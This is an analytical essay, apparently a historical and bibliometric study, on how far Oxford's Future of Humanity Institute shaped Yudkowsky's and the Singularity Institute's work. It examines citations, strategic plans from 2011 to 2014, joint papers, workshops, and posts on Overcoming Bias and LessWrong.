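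Yudkowsky probably didn't leave out Bostrom's paper from jealousy of a rival. The paper was short and non-technical, so it fits the description of what the search found, and he may not have considered it major. He also left out his own work. None of the 103 references in the two chapters is to anything he wrote, even though *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* covered the same problem at much greater length.

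Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments and criticism on the chapter, including Bostrom, Ćirković, Hanson and Hibbard. None of the four rules counts acknowledgements, though comments on a draft can change a paper more than a citation does. Since Bostrom read the draft, Yudkowsky is unlikely to have left out Bostrom's article because he didn't know about it.

### One reference and 22 uses of a term

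The chapter on biases has the longest reference list of the four documents and the lowest Oxford share. Of its 67 entries, only one, *Existential Risks*, is by someone at FHI. Eleven were written or edited by Daniel Kahneman or Amos Tversky, the psychologists who founded the study of these biases.

Yudkowsky cites Bostrom once, in brackets, in a section on how films and novels distort people's expectations. He calls the mistake of treating fiction as a precedent "generalization from fictional evidence", and mentions Bostrom's hypothesised "good-story bias" as a related concept. The remark is an aside, and the reference is among those the paper depends on least.

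The term "existential risk", in the singular or plural, occurs 22 times in the running text and once more in the title of Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky never defines the term in this chapter or credits Bostrom with it, although he writes that any committee considering a possible physics disaster should include someone who knows what it means. A reader looking for a definition would have to guess that it was in Bostrom's paper, which the chapter cites for good-story bias.

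Without Yudkowsky's aside about fiction, the chapter would have an Oxford count of zero but would still use the term 22 times.

This happens because each experiment on anchoring or overconfidence supplies a separate fact and needs its own citation, while a concept that organises the whole discussion needs one citation at most, and none once readers know it. In a review of experiments, a tally of references therefore mainly shows who supplied the evidence. It will always make a psychologist with six relevant studies look more important than a philosopher who named the subject. The loss of citations for familiar concepts is a small-scale example of what Merton called obliteration by incorporation. In 2001 Yudkowsky introduced the term with Bostrom's name and a quotation, and used it ten times in three paragraphs, but five years later he used it as ordinary vocabulary.

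Counting each of the 22 uses of the term as separate evidence of influence would overstate it. Sixteen are in the conclusion, and the other six are spread over four of the ten numbered sections. The chapter's psychology doesn't depend on the term, and the sections on availability, hindsight, scope neglect and calibration don't use it at all.

The conclusion would be harder to write without Bostrom's term. There Yudkowsky argues that dangers as different as asteroids, engineered viruses and nanotechnological war should be studied together, because they share problems that a specialist in one of them won't automatically know about. Two examples are experts' overconfidence and the strange calm with which people discuss the end of humanity. He wants a field of study with its own curriculum. To argue for one, he needed a word for the category, and Bostrom had supplied it. The obvious substitutes,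 "global catastrophe" and "global risks", appear once each in the running text, and neither conveys the permanence that makes the stakes so high.

In the final paragraph, Yudkowsky claims that the stakes extend beyond the six billion people then alive to all the galaxies that humanity's descendants might reach. Bostrom had made that case three years earlier in *Astronomical Waste*, with estimates of how many lives were at stake. Yudkowsky doesn't cite the paper, but the idea was common among transhumanists, and he could easily have had it without reading Bostrom.

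Part of the explanation is that Bostrom was one of the book's editors and *Existential Risks* was among its starting points, so Yudkowsky could expect his readers to meet the term elsewhere in the volume. In his other chapter, which has the same draft date, he also credited Bostrom with the definition. Yudkowsky therefore acknowledged the debt across the two chapters, which a count of each chapter separately will miss.

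### Arguments Yudkowsky took from his own earlier work

The AI chapter has another source that its reference list doesn't show, *Creating Friendly AI*. In that 2001 document, Yudkowsky argued that faster computers make it easier to build an AI but do little to make it easier to build a friendly one, so the gap between the two gets more dangerous every year. He repeats the argument in the AI chapter and turns it into a joke, a "law of mad science" by which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Both documents also argue that humanity should tackle friendly AI before nanotechnology, because success with AI would help with nanotechnology more than the reverse.

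In 2001 he compared letting many independent superintelligences run free to turning over a deck of cards, since the ace of spades is bound to come up eventually. Even this comparison reappears in 2006, with the ace of clubs instead.

None of these arguments comes with a reference to the earlier document, so they add nothing to Yudkowsky's total in a count of references. Reference lists understate Oxford's role, as critics of founder-centred histories sometimes argue, but they also understate how much Yudkowsky drew on his own earlier work. In the AI chapter, that work accounts for much more of the argument than the three Oxford entries do.

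It is less clear who first proposed an order for developing technologies. The published version of *Existential Risks* makes a similar proposal, to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Both men were writing in the spring of 2001 and reading the same mailing list, so neither the references nor the publication dates show who had the idea first.

In the chapter on biases, Yudkowsky describes the change of mind that matters most for the question of Bostrom's influence. He recalls that when he first thought about future technologies, AI didn't worry him because he expected such large benefits from it. He began to worry after he worked through the problems in much greater detail. He doesn't mention the arguments with Bostrom in 1998 and 1999, or anyone else's. Yet in the same chapter he recounts how he discovered research on biases through a casual description online, whose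 author, when asked, directed him to a standard collection of papers. So he was willing to acknowledge this kind of influence when he remembered it. This is some evidence that he thought he had changed his mind about AI on his own, but it is weak because people are poor judges of where their opinions come from, as several of the experiments in his chapter demonstrate.

### Whether citations of Oxford rose by 2010

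The staff share rises from 8% in the AI chapter to 19% in the 2010 summary. The AI chapter is the right one to compare because it has the same subject. The share may have risen because Oxford's influence grew, because new authors cited more fully than Yudkowsky did, or because FHI published more that was worth citing.

The availability of new work explains less than one might expect. Apart from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the used-work count leaves out, the roadmap is the only staff work in the summary's list that was published after August 2006. Yudkowsky could have cited the other three, all by Bostrom, in the AI chapter, but he cited only one.

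Two of those three appear in the summary only as recommended reading, a section the AI chapter's references don't have. A fair comparison uses only works cited in the body of each text. On that basis, the AI chapter has three staff works out of 36 (8%) and the web version of the summary has two out of 23 (9%), so there is almost no rise.

The numbers are also too small to show that the share stayed flat. The safest conclusion is that these documents contain no good evidence of a rise.

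The roadmap is still the best candidate for real influence by FHI as an institution. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky treated copying a human brain into a computer as unlikely to happen before AI. Two years later Sandberg and Bostrom published the roadmap, a technical plan for doing it, and by 2010 the subject was among the summary's four research programmes, with the roadmap as its source. This sequence is consistent with influence from Oxford, but also with the arrival of co-authors who were more interested in the subject than Yudkowsky was.

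We can't separate Yudkowsky's citation habits from his colleagues' using the table, because he wrote the three earlier documents alone and the only joint paper is also the latest. His own habits varied with his subject. His chapter on biases has 67 references and his chapter on AI risk has 36, though both drafts have the same date. Yudkowsky explains that biases are an established science, so a writer need only cite the literature, whereas there was almost no literature on AI risk. A low Oxford count in one of his papers may therefore reflect the topic more than any reluctance to cite.

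The table includes none of the institute's mathematical papers, so no comparison with them is possible here. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky cites the mathematician Henry Rice on predicting what a program will do, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on an AI that proves its changes to itself correct. He cites Bostrom and Sandberg for the definition of catastrophe and for forecasts of computing power. If later papers kept this division, the mathematical ones would have few Oxford references even if Bostrom's arguments had persuaded the researchers that the problem was worth solving.

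### Papers after 2010

Two early versions of a later paper are relevant to citing habits. *Intelligence Explosion*, a draft that Salamon and Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong for comments, opens with a list of earlier discussions of whether machines would far surpass humanity and what to do about it, including work by Alan Turing, Good and Vinge, a 2003 work by Bostrom, and Yudkowsky's AI chapter. Most of these works existed when Yudkowsky wrote that he could find nothing major to cite. He did cite Good and Vinge, and he was asking a narrower question, about AI as a cause of global catastrophe. Even so, his colleagues seem to have cited earlier work more readily than he did, which benefited Bostrom. This is modest support for the explanation that new authors cited more fully.

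The other version makes any count of references in the finished paper hard to interpret. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom 2011), an abstract with the same subtitle, describes a chain of events leading to AI systems "whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". The same words appear in the draft by Salamon and Muehlhauser, which no longer lists Bostrom as an author. Whether or not he wrote that sentence, text he had put his name to ended up in a Singularity Institute paper, and a count of references would not include it.

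The affiliate count has a different problem in these years, because it can treat disagreement with Hanson as evidence of Oxford's influence. The institute's own edition of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) still describes him as a research associate of FHI, so every reference to his side of the debate counts as a reference to Oxford. Hanson thought it unlikely that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would outrun the rest of the world. A paper that tried to refute him at length could have the highest Oxford count of all.

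## What strategy documents and joint work show

The Singularity Institute published strategic plans in August 2011, April 2013 and June 2014. The plans have no reference lists, so the table instead counts every appearance of FHI's name or initials and of Bostrom's surname.

| Plan | FHI | Bostrom | Context of each mention of FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 1 | 0 | Possible partner for workshops |
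| April 2013 | 5 | 6 | Its growing outreach; its unwritten expertise; an argument for doing research; joint research; its own strategic research |
| June 2014 | 3 | 0 | Most outreach left to it; most strategic research left to it; the success of its outreach |

Only one of the nine mentions of FHI credits it with an argument. Five are about work that FHI was already doing or that the Singularity Institute wanted to leave to it.

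### The plans of 2011, 2013 and 2014

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) mentions FHI near the end, in a list of things the institute would do if its fundraising grew by $500,000. One was to run workshops on AI, perhaps with "sympathetic organizations like the Future of Humanity Institute". The plan describes the Singularity Institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It names six key publications, all by the institute's own people, though one is Yudkowsky's AI chapter from the book that Bostrom co-edited. It also lists LessWrong as a key achievement but doesn't mention that the site had opened under FHI's name.

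The claim to be the only such organisation is defensible if "dedicated" means working on nothing else, since the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also studied human enhancement and many other subjects. But FHI had required participants in a workshop at its AI conference that January to read about 125 pages of Bostrom's draft book.

By April 2013 the institute had given up both the Singularity Summit and its rationality training. In its new plan, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It cut outreach partly because FHI was doing more and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was beginning to do the same. Both had more prestige than the Singularity Institute.

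The other four mentions of FHI are about research, mainly "strategic research" on how technologies will develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. The plan says that much of this knowledge had been available only in conversation with experts, such as those at the two institutes, and that the institutes often did such research together. It also welcomes FHI's own work on the subject.

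The one argument credited to FHI, that careful research now can improve humanity's chances, is very general. The Singularity Institute agrees with it and refers readers to Bostrom's essay *Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark*. This agreement doesn't show that the institute learned the idea from FHI, since it could hardly have existed since 2000 without believing something similar.

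Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence*, probably mattered more. Four of the plan's six mentions of him refer to it, though it was still a year from publication. The plan lists the book as one of three reasons not to spend much in 2013 on explaining existing ideas. The institute expected it to help new researchers catch up on analysis that nobody had written down clearly. This is the clearest case of Oxford's influence in any of the plans, but the influence was on the institute's spending, and it doesn't show that anyone there had changed their mind about AI.

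MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) leaves most outreach and most strategic research to FHI and others. It also cites FHI's success with the public as evidence that the new approach was working. AI researchers had begun to ask what technical work they could do, and MIRI was preparing an answer.

Mentions of Bostrom's name fall from six to zero in the 2014 plan, although MIRI was heavily involved with *Superintelligence*, his most important work on AI, which was about to come out. In a review of its work in 2013, MIRI reports that its staff spent more than 100 hours that year commenting on drafts of the book. It also intended to help promote the book and to publish a reading guide.

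### Why FHI appears more often after 2011

The increase from one mention to five is mostly explained by the two institutes dividing the work between them. FHI's growing influence may also have contributed, as may a change to a writer with a higher opinion of FHI.

The other groups named in the 2014 plan are the best evidence that its mention counts don't measure intellectual influence. CSER and the Future of Life Institute, which the plan places at MIT, each get three mentions, the same as FHI. Both were so new that the plan leaves strategic research to them only "if they hire researchers", so they can't have shaped the Singularity Institute's thinking as much as FHI had by then.

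By 2013 FHI also had people to whom the institute could leave some of the work, since Armstrong and Dewey had both arrived after the first plan came out. In January 2012 Sandberg (2012) forwarded an advertisement for the Alexander Tamas fellowship, a three-year Oxford post on machine superintelligence, to the Extropians' mailing list. Dewey held that post, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015).

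A change of author does not fully explain the difference between the plans, because Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, also helped write the first one. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalls that as an intern he spent over a hundred hours writing it with everyone else in the organisation. The LessWrong announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), particularly credits him and Louie Helm, another staff member.

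Muehlhauser thought well of FHI around the time of the plan that mentions it once. About a month after that plan, in September 2011, Kaj Sotala (2011), a Finnish writer whom the Singularity Institute later hired, published *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison for donors of the two organisations' output. He found FHI's record more impressive overall, though less focused on AI. Muehlhauser replied that the two were "quite nicely complementary", and that he knew of no philosophy institute that had published so much original and important work so quickly.

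His authority did change. In 2011 he was drafting for a board that had to ratify the plan and for a president, Michael Vassar, who signed the opening letter. By contrast, the 2014 plan is written in the first person. The documents also had different purposes. The first, with its long lists of financial and staffing policies, was partly meant to reassure donors, and an organisation asking for money has a reason to call itself the only one of its kind. The later two explain why the institute was giving up some of its activities, which is hard to do without mentioning who else was pursuing them.

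Muehlhauser had considered such a division well before 2013. Soon after he became director, he said in the video Q&A that the institute might one day drop its outreach and keep only a core team working on Friendly AI. At the time, he expected the movement for effective charitable giving, not FHI, to take over the outreach.

None of this rules out that Oxford's influence also grew. The 2013 plan drew on advice from more than twenty unnamed people outside the organisation, some of whom may have worked at FHI.

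### Papers written or edited together

The two institutes look closer in their joint publications than in their plans. A LessWrong post, *Three new papers on AI risk*, lists the Singularity Institute's peer-reviewed publications from its founding to 2012. The institute's staff had only four in its first eleven years, up to the end of 2011, all by Yudkowsky. Two of those were chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited.

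The post first listed four staff publications for 2012. Bostrom co-wrote two of them, a paper with Carl Shulman on whether evolution's success in producing intelligence shows that AI is feasible and a chapter with Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI. The schedule then slipped, and a later update kept only the paper with Shulman. It added two papers by Sotala, who had joined the staff late in the year, and one by Armstrong and Sotala. Two of the four publications still had an FHI co-author, but Bostrom had co-written only one.

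If we include the institute's unpaid research associates, the share with an FHI editor or co-author falls to two in five up to 2011 and two in eight for 2012, whichever version of the list we use.

In 2013 the institute produced four papers aimed at journals, and three of them had FHI co-authors. Shulman and Bostrom wrote about selecting embryos for intelligence, Muehlhauser and Bostrom about why the world needs Friendly AI, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman about how a race to build AI could lead competitors to neglect safety. MIRI also lists four papers that it published itself and four chapters in an academic book, none with an FHI co-author, so three of the twelve works were joint.

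The journal papers are unrepresentative because the Singularity Institute didn't much value journals. In the video Q&A, Muehlhauser said that publishing in one could take up to two years, and that most of the effort went into polishing a text after the important thinking was done. He preferred blog posts and working papers. Academics at Oxford had more reason to want journal publications, so papers with an Oxford co-author were presumably more likely to appear there. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the institute claimed more than 30 research papers of all kinds. Counting only peer-reviewed work will exaggerate how much of its output came from collaboration with FHI.

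### How to count joint work

An article by Shulman and Bostrom could add to the evidence for influence in both directions. If a Singularity Institute paper cites it, the citation is a reference to Oxford work under the staff and institute counts, because Bostrom directed FHI. If an FHI paper cites it, the citation is a reference to Singularity Institute work under the reverse count, because Shulman was on the institute's staff.

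This problem arises in practice with the paper on AI races. MIRI includes it in its own output for 2013, and a LessWrong post, *Link dump: Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, lists it as FHI's technical report 2013-1.

One could give each institute full credit for a joint paper, or divide the credit by the number of authors. The difference is large.

| Singularity Institute publications | Number | Joint with FHI | FHI's share, full credit | FHI's share, divided credit |
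|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed, by staff, as first listed for 2012 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Journal papers, 2013 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 42% |
| All formal papers and chapters, 2013 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 14% |

The 42% comes from adding a half for each two-author paper and two thirds for the paper on AI races, then dividing by four. Dividing the credit gives a fairer estimate of who did the work, but it assumes that co-authors contribute equally and still can't show who gave whom an idea.

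For a study of influence, it seems best to treat references to joint papers as self-citations by both institutes, reported in a separate column and left out of the counts in either direction. This can change the results considerably. Two of the six examples of strategic research in the 2013 plan, Shulman and Bostrom's paper and Armstrong and Sotala's, have FHI co-authors. FHI's share is a third if it gets full credit for these papers and a sixth if the credit is divided. If the joint papers are counted separately, none of the remaining four examples is FHI's independent work.

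Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* still count as his own work. Bostrom's role as editor is ambiguous evidence of Oxford's influence. An editor chooses contributors and can ask for changes, so Bostrom may have influenced what Yudkowsky wrote, but the invitation also suggests that Bostrom already thought Yudkowsky had something worth publishing.

### Who contributed what

Published papers rarely show how their authors divided the work. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, lists both men's institutes on its title page but doesn't assign any section to either of them. The paper argues that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to give up predicting its individual moves to make it play better than they could. This passage cites a 2006 work by Yudkowsky, so that part of the argument probably came from him. The paper also proposes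 that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on silicon or neurons. It cites no earlier work by either author for this proposal, and a reader can't tell whose idea it was.

Of the six joint papers mentioned so far, three list the authors alphabetically, so the order of names isn't evidence of who did more. In the other three, Shulman or Muehlhauser comes before Bostrom. If the order reflects how much each person did, the Singularity Institute's authors took the lead on all three. This is weak evidence, because a senior academic may put a junior colleague first.

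In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Two Singularity Institute researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had compiled the predictions from the literature. Armstrong and Sotala reported that many forecasters put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s. They found no sign that people tend to predict it for the end of their own lives. According to a note later added to the Singularity Institute's newsletter, the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

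The data for this paper came from the Singularity Institute and the analysis was shared, but any reference to the paper would count as a reference to Oxford in the staff count. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* presents the project as Sotala's analysis, in collaboration with Armstrong, but also quotes Sandberg, at FHI, who names Armstrong first.

In its review of 2013, MIRI describes a large backlog of strategic research, built up with its collaborators at FHI, that was finished but not explained anywhere. Writers at either institute could draw on this research but had nothing to cite. A later paper that set it out would look like the original work of whoever wrote it.

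### Workshops and shared staff

The joint workshop of November 2013 is weak evidence of Oxford's influence. FHI provided the venue, but the workshop was the fifth in a series that the Singularity Institute had begun in Berkeley a year earlier, and the topics were the institute's own. MIRI (2013) advertised work on agents that can reason about themselves, on combining logic with probability, and on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The July workshop had covered much the same topics.

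MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists eleven participants at the 2013 Oxford workshop. Three had Oxford affiliations, and two of them, Armstrong and Dewey, worked at FHI. Both had also attended the three-week workshop in Berkeley that April, but no one from FHI is listed for the other three workshops of 2013. They were two of the year's 35 participants. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a December workshop in Berkeley built on progress made in Oxford and led to seven technical reports. In this case, FHI's researchers contributed to a research programme that the Singularity Institute had designed.

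FHI also hosted a workshop to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. It was part of the MIRIx series, which the Singularity Institute funded but left others to organise. FHI's notice names eight attendees, three of them under FHI and one under MIRI. It lists Dewey under a separate Oxford programme on future technology, although that programme was based at FHI, so counting by the printed labels would leave him out of FHI's total.

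Dewey is hard to classify under any rule. A TEDxVienna speaker biography lists him as both a research fellow at FHI and a research associate of the Singularity Institute. He was already an associate when he published *Learning What to Value* in 2011, before he went to Oxford. The 2013 plan cites that paper as an example of mathematical research on Friendly AI. The staff count includes it as an Oxford reference because FHI had hired him by then, though he wrote it while he was a Singularity Institute associate and not yet at Oxford.

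Armstrong similarly attended the institute's workshop on decision theory in March 2010, about eighteen months before he took up his post at FHI, and contributed to the mailing list that grew out of it. Shulman later went from the institute to FHI too. EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* (2021) describes him as a former research fellow of the Singularity Institute and a research associate of FHI, but gives no start date for the FHI post.

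All three had worked with the Singularity Institute before they held positions at FHI. People take ideas with them when they move, so these careers suggest that California had some influence on Oxford. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Armstrong and Dewey continued to work with the Singularity Institute after they moved, so they could also have brought ideas back from Oxford.

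## Counting references on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias to framing new technologies as "total tech wars", in which each side expects a fight to the death. Yudkowsky replied on 30 November with "Singletons Rule OK", which relies on Bostrom's concept of a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation. Yudkowsky gave an almost identical definition and used it to define a "winner-take-all" technology as one that gives some local group the option of becoming a singleton. He treated whether the group would then shoot or starve anyone as a separate question, and referred readers to Bostrom's paper for the possibility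 of good singletons as well as bad ones.

The version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in 2013 has twelve links in the body of the post. Eight lead to Yudkowsky's own earlier posts, two to Bostrom's paper and two to papers by Hanson. The post contains one reference to Bostrom if we count works, two if we count links, three if we count uses of his name (including two of "Bostromian"), and twelve if we count uses of the word "singleton".

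It also predates the institute references in the papers, where the count is zero until 2010. Bostrom's article came out in 2006, so it counts as FHI work by date of publication, though he may have had the idea earlier. Yudkowsky used it in an argument two years before the Singularity Institute's summary cited the brain emulation roadmap.

### How blog posts differ from papers

Blog posts usually have links instead of a reference list, and an author can link any phrase without naming the work it cites. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky warns of a race to "burn the cosmic commons" and links the phrase to Hanson's paper on competition to colonise space. The sentence doesn't mention Hanson, so a search of the visible text for his name would miss the reference.

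Bloggers also use ideas without linking to or naming their source. The day before Yudkowsky's post, Hanson quoted Carl Shulman on how somebody might use a workforce of emulated brains to create "a global singleton". The quotation doesn't mention Bostrom. An early LessWrong post, *The mind-killer*, calls existential risk a major theme of Overcoming Bias and of Yudkowsky's work, and that passage doesn't mention Bostrom either. Regular readers may have known where both terms came from, but a newcomer could easily have thought they were Yudkowsky's.

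Comments, which published papers don't have, can contain information that nobody published elsewhere. To explain why FHI's early research was so scattered, Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment by someone at the institute, who blamed the lack of unrestricted funds. In an *Open thread*, a commenter with "Oxford colleagues" summarises the view of the philosopher Steve Clarke, apparently one of them, that moral intuitions can contain relevant information but we should work out rationally what it is. The comment passed an idea directly from Oxford to the forum's readers without a link or title.

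Old links often break. Sandberg cites archived copies of FHI's first newsletter, its notice about Overcoming Bias and its first achievements report. Bostrom's paper on singletons is now at a slightly different address from the one Yudkowsky linked to. A dead link can still be counted if the post's code survives, but it may be impossible to tell what the writer wanted readers to see.

Editors also change links. The reprint of "Singletons Rule OK" links to Yudkowsky's earlier posts on LessWrong, which didn't exist when the post was published in November 2008, so somebody must have replaced the original links. The foreword also mentions "additional citations", so the post may not have had twelve links when it first appeared on Overcoming Bias.

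### A procedure for counting

Someone with access to the full text of both sites could count Oxford references as follows.

1. Obtain a list of posts with their dates, authors and addresses. LessWrong's *Article summaries* lists articles in date order from 2006, though it is unfinished. The user riceissa, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, provides a good model for a single author, with the time of each post to the second.
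2. Search the code of each post for links to nickbostrom.com and fhi.ox.ac.uk, and to the separate websites of FHI's conferences.
3. Search the text for the institute's name and initials, its researchers' surnames and the titles of their main works.
4. Keep posts and comments in separate totals, since a popular post can attract hundreds of comments.
5. Merge duplicate copies of the same post.
6. For each year, divide the number of posts with at least one Oxford reference by the number of posts published.
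7. Read a random sample of the posts with references, and record what each reference is for. It may supply evidence or a definition, give the writer something to dispute, or merely announce that a work exists.

The third step is necessary because a search for links alone can miss most of the references. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a LessWrong post from 2012, lists 82 works. Nine (11%) are by people then on FHI's staff: five by Bostrom alone, one by Armstrong alone, and three that one or both of them wrote with others. A search for links to Bostrom's website and FHI's would find only two of the nine, both linked to Bostrom's site, while a search for "Bostrom" and "Armstrong" would find all of them. One entry links to the Singularity Institute's site, because Armstrong wrote that paper with Shulman. A search for links probably misses fewer references in ordinary posts, since bloggers tend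 to link to what they discuss.

A search can count the same post more than once. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* explains that one post can have many addresses, especially if the author has renamed it, but that all contain the same short identifying code. LessWrong also imported posts and comments from Overcoming Bias, so anyone who searches both sites will find much of Yudkowsky's early work twice. A later series of "reruns" re-announced his old posts in their original order. One of these, *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK*, has a two-sentence summary that uses the word "singleton". Counting it as new would mistake an argument from 2008 for evidence of Bostrom's influence years later.

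Counts of posts per year are available but not quite settled. *History of LessWrong: Some Data Graphics* (2018), by a user called Said, plots posts per month and offers the data for download. A member of the team running the site replied that the team's own graphs, which left out posts marked as spam, looked somewhat different. Another user pointed out that he himself appeared twice among the most prolific authors, under two names. Duplicate names like these could make us miss posts by FHI's staff.

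LessWrong banned discussion of human-level AI in its first months, so a low number of references to Bostrom on AI in early 2009 would mostly reflect that rule, even if the yearly figures are correct. *The mind-killer* appeared the day after the ban ended.

### What the available figures show

There seems to be no site-wide count of links to Oxford, and the available figures measure readership. *LessWrong analytics* reports 52.2 million page views and 19.7 million visits between 26 February 2009 and 3 January 2017. None of the twenty most-viewed posts has Bostrom, FHI or Oxford in its title. The most viewed was "Don't Get Offended", which apparently ranked high in Google searches for that phrase, so page views are a poor guide to what regular readers cared about.

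Post titles can be searched without the full text. The list by riceissa has 122 posts by Yudkowsky from June 2009 to the end of 2014, excluding the Sequences, his main series of essays on rationality. One title mentions FHI ("FHI postdoc at Oxford", a job notice), two mention Hanson, and four mention the Singularity Institute, its summit or its fundraising drives.

Thirteen minutes after that notice, Yudkowsky posted "Outlawing Anthropics", about what we can infer from our own existence as observers. Bostrom had written a book on the subject. A search of titles would count the job notice but miss this post, even if it cites him, so the figure of one in 122 is much too crude to measure influence. The list also has nothing from 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out.

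LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)* tag covers 29 posts, eight of them from before 2015 (two from 2011, one from 2012, two from 2013 and three from 2014). The next table sorts these eight by purpose, based mainly on their titles. For comparison, it also includes five posts without the tag: "Singletons Rule OK", the job notice, the AI risk bibliography, a list of FHI's technical reports, and *Other Existential Risks*, which draws on FHI's page of lectures from its 2008 conference.

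| Purpose of the post | Tagged, to 2014 | Untagged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Oxford work or material in an argument | 0 | 2 |
| Presents an Oxford book | 1 | 0 |
| Lists works | 0 | 2 |
| Discusses money, jobs, prizes or the institutes' records | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

Seven of the eight tagged posts discuss FHI as an organisation to fund, work for or compare with others. The exception is "A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*". The posts are evidence that LessWrong's readers knew of FHI and were interested in its finances, but they provide little evidence of whether those readers used its research.

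Both posts that use Oxford material are outside the tag. *Other Existential Risks* questions the Singularity Institute's focus on unsafe AI, and makes real use of Oxford's work by citing FHI's lectures to show that this is only one of several dangers. The lectures' conference had its own website, so a link to them might not lead to either of the two main Oxford addresses.

This set is too small to show how common any of these purposes was. The five untagged posts are examples rather than a random sample, and the tag favours posts about the institute over posts that merely cite it. Even if the eight tagged posts were a random sample, finding none that used Oxford work in an argument would be compatible with a true share of up to 37%. A random sample of 200 posts would give the share to within about seven percentage points. Three posts in 2014 and two in 2011 are also too few to establish a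 trend, particularly without the number of posts published each year.

### A post that lists FHI's technical reports

The untagged post about FHI's technical reports shows why the last step of the procedure matters. It links to all nine reports that FHI numbered from 2008 to 2013, briefly describes each one, and gives the citation format. The reports include the brain emulation roadmap, two surveys of opinion at FHI's conferences, and Armstrong's "Utility Indifference", on making an AI indifferent to certain events so that safety precautions work better.

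Some descriptions include results, such as the finding that teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race take the most risks when they know their own or their rivals' capabilities. But the post only announces the reports and draws no conclusions from them.

If we count works cited, this post has nine references to FHI, or eight without the joint paper with Shulman, and "Singletons Rule OK" has one. This post would then look eight or nine times as indebted to Oxford, although only "Singletons Rule OK" takes anything from it. Counting each post once, however many works it cites, removes most of this distortion. That method still treats the two posts as equal, so we have to read them to tell whether each one announces work or uses it.

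An announcement can still help to explain how a work reached someone who later used it. A reader may have found the roadmap through this post and then used it in a post of their own, and that later post would be the evidence of influence.

### Overcoming Bias as an FHI project

Links also understate what FHI did for Overcoming Bias, because writers had no particular reason to acknowledge its role by linking to Oxford in their posts. Sandberg describes the blog's launch as part of FHI's outreach, and the blog as the "seed" of LessWrong. At the time, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* called the blog part of FHI, and in March 2007 the POSIWID blog recommended it as "hosted by" the institute.

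Bylines show how much FHI's people contributed directly. The LessWrong Wiki lists the first 48 posts, from 20 November to 14 December 2006. Hanson wrote 24, the computer scientist Hal Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. FHI's salaried staff wrote three (6%), two by Bostrom and one by Nicholas Shackel. Including two by Guy Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, raises Oxford's share to 10%. Counting Hanson as an FHI research associate raises FHI's share to 56%, but this mostly reflects how much he blogged.

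Bostrom's second post had more effect than this tally suggests. On 25 November he defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. The next day Hanson and Yudkowsky both posted on the same question, and neither adopted his definition. Hanson preferred to think of a bias as a "cheaply avoidable error", while Yudkowsky thought it better to start from observed patterns of mistakes. Bostrom seems to have helped set the topic for both of them, but a count of references would record at most two disagreements.

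None of the 48 titles mentions AI or human extinction. FHI helped start a blog about human error, and Yudkowsky later also wrote about AI there. FHI's role in starting the blog is therefore poor evidence that his arguments about AI came from Oxford.

It seems better to leave FHI's support for Overcoming Bias out of the count and report it separately, as evidence that FHI helped Yudkowsky find readers. Correcting for FHI's institutional role by treating everything on the blog as an FHI publication would give absurd results. The eight links in "Singletons Rule OK" to Yudkowsky's earlier posts would become references to Oxford work, because those posts first appeared on the blog. If we also counted Hanson's two papers under the affiliate rule, all twelve links would be Oxford references.

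### Posts by FHI's own staff

Some of the references to Oxford on LessWrong were written by people at Oxford. Armstrong was posting there from about 2010 and joined FHI's staff in September 2011. When he discussed Bostrom's work after that date, he was citing his own director. Such posts aren't evidence that anyone in California had adopted the ideas.

"General Purpose Intelligence: Arguing the Orthogonality Thesis" is an example of work from FHI that was posted on LessWrong. It argues for the thesis, named by Bostrom, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Hanson and Yudkowsky list the LessWrong post in their bibliography as the preprint of Armstrong's forthcoming journal article. Someone counting references carelessly would take the post as evidence that LessWrong had taken up a thesis from Oxford. When another writer cites the post, someone searching for links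 can make the opposite mistake and credit the work to LessWrong, because the link goes there.

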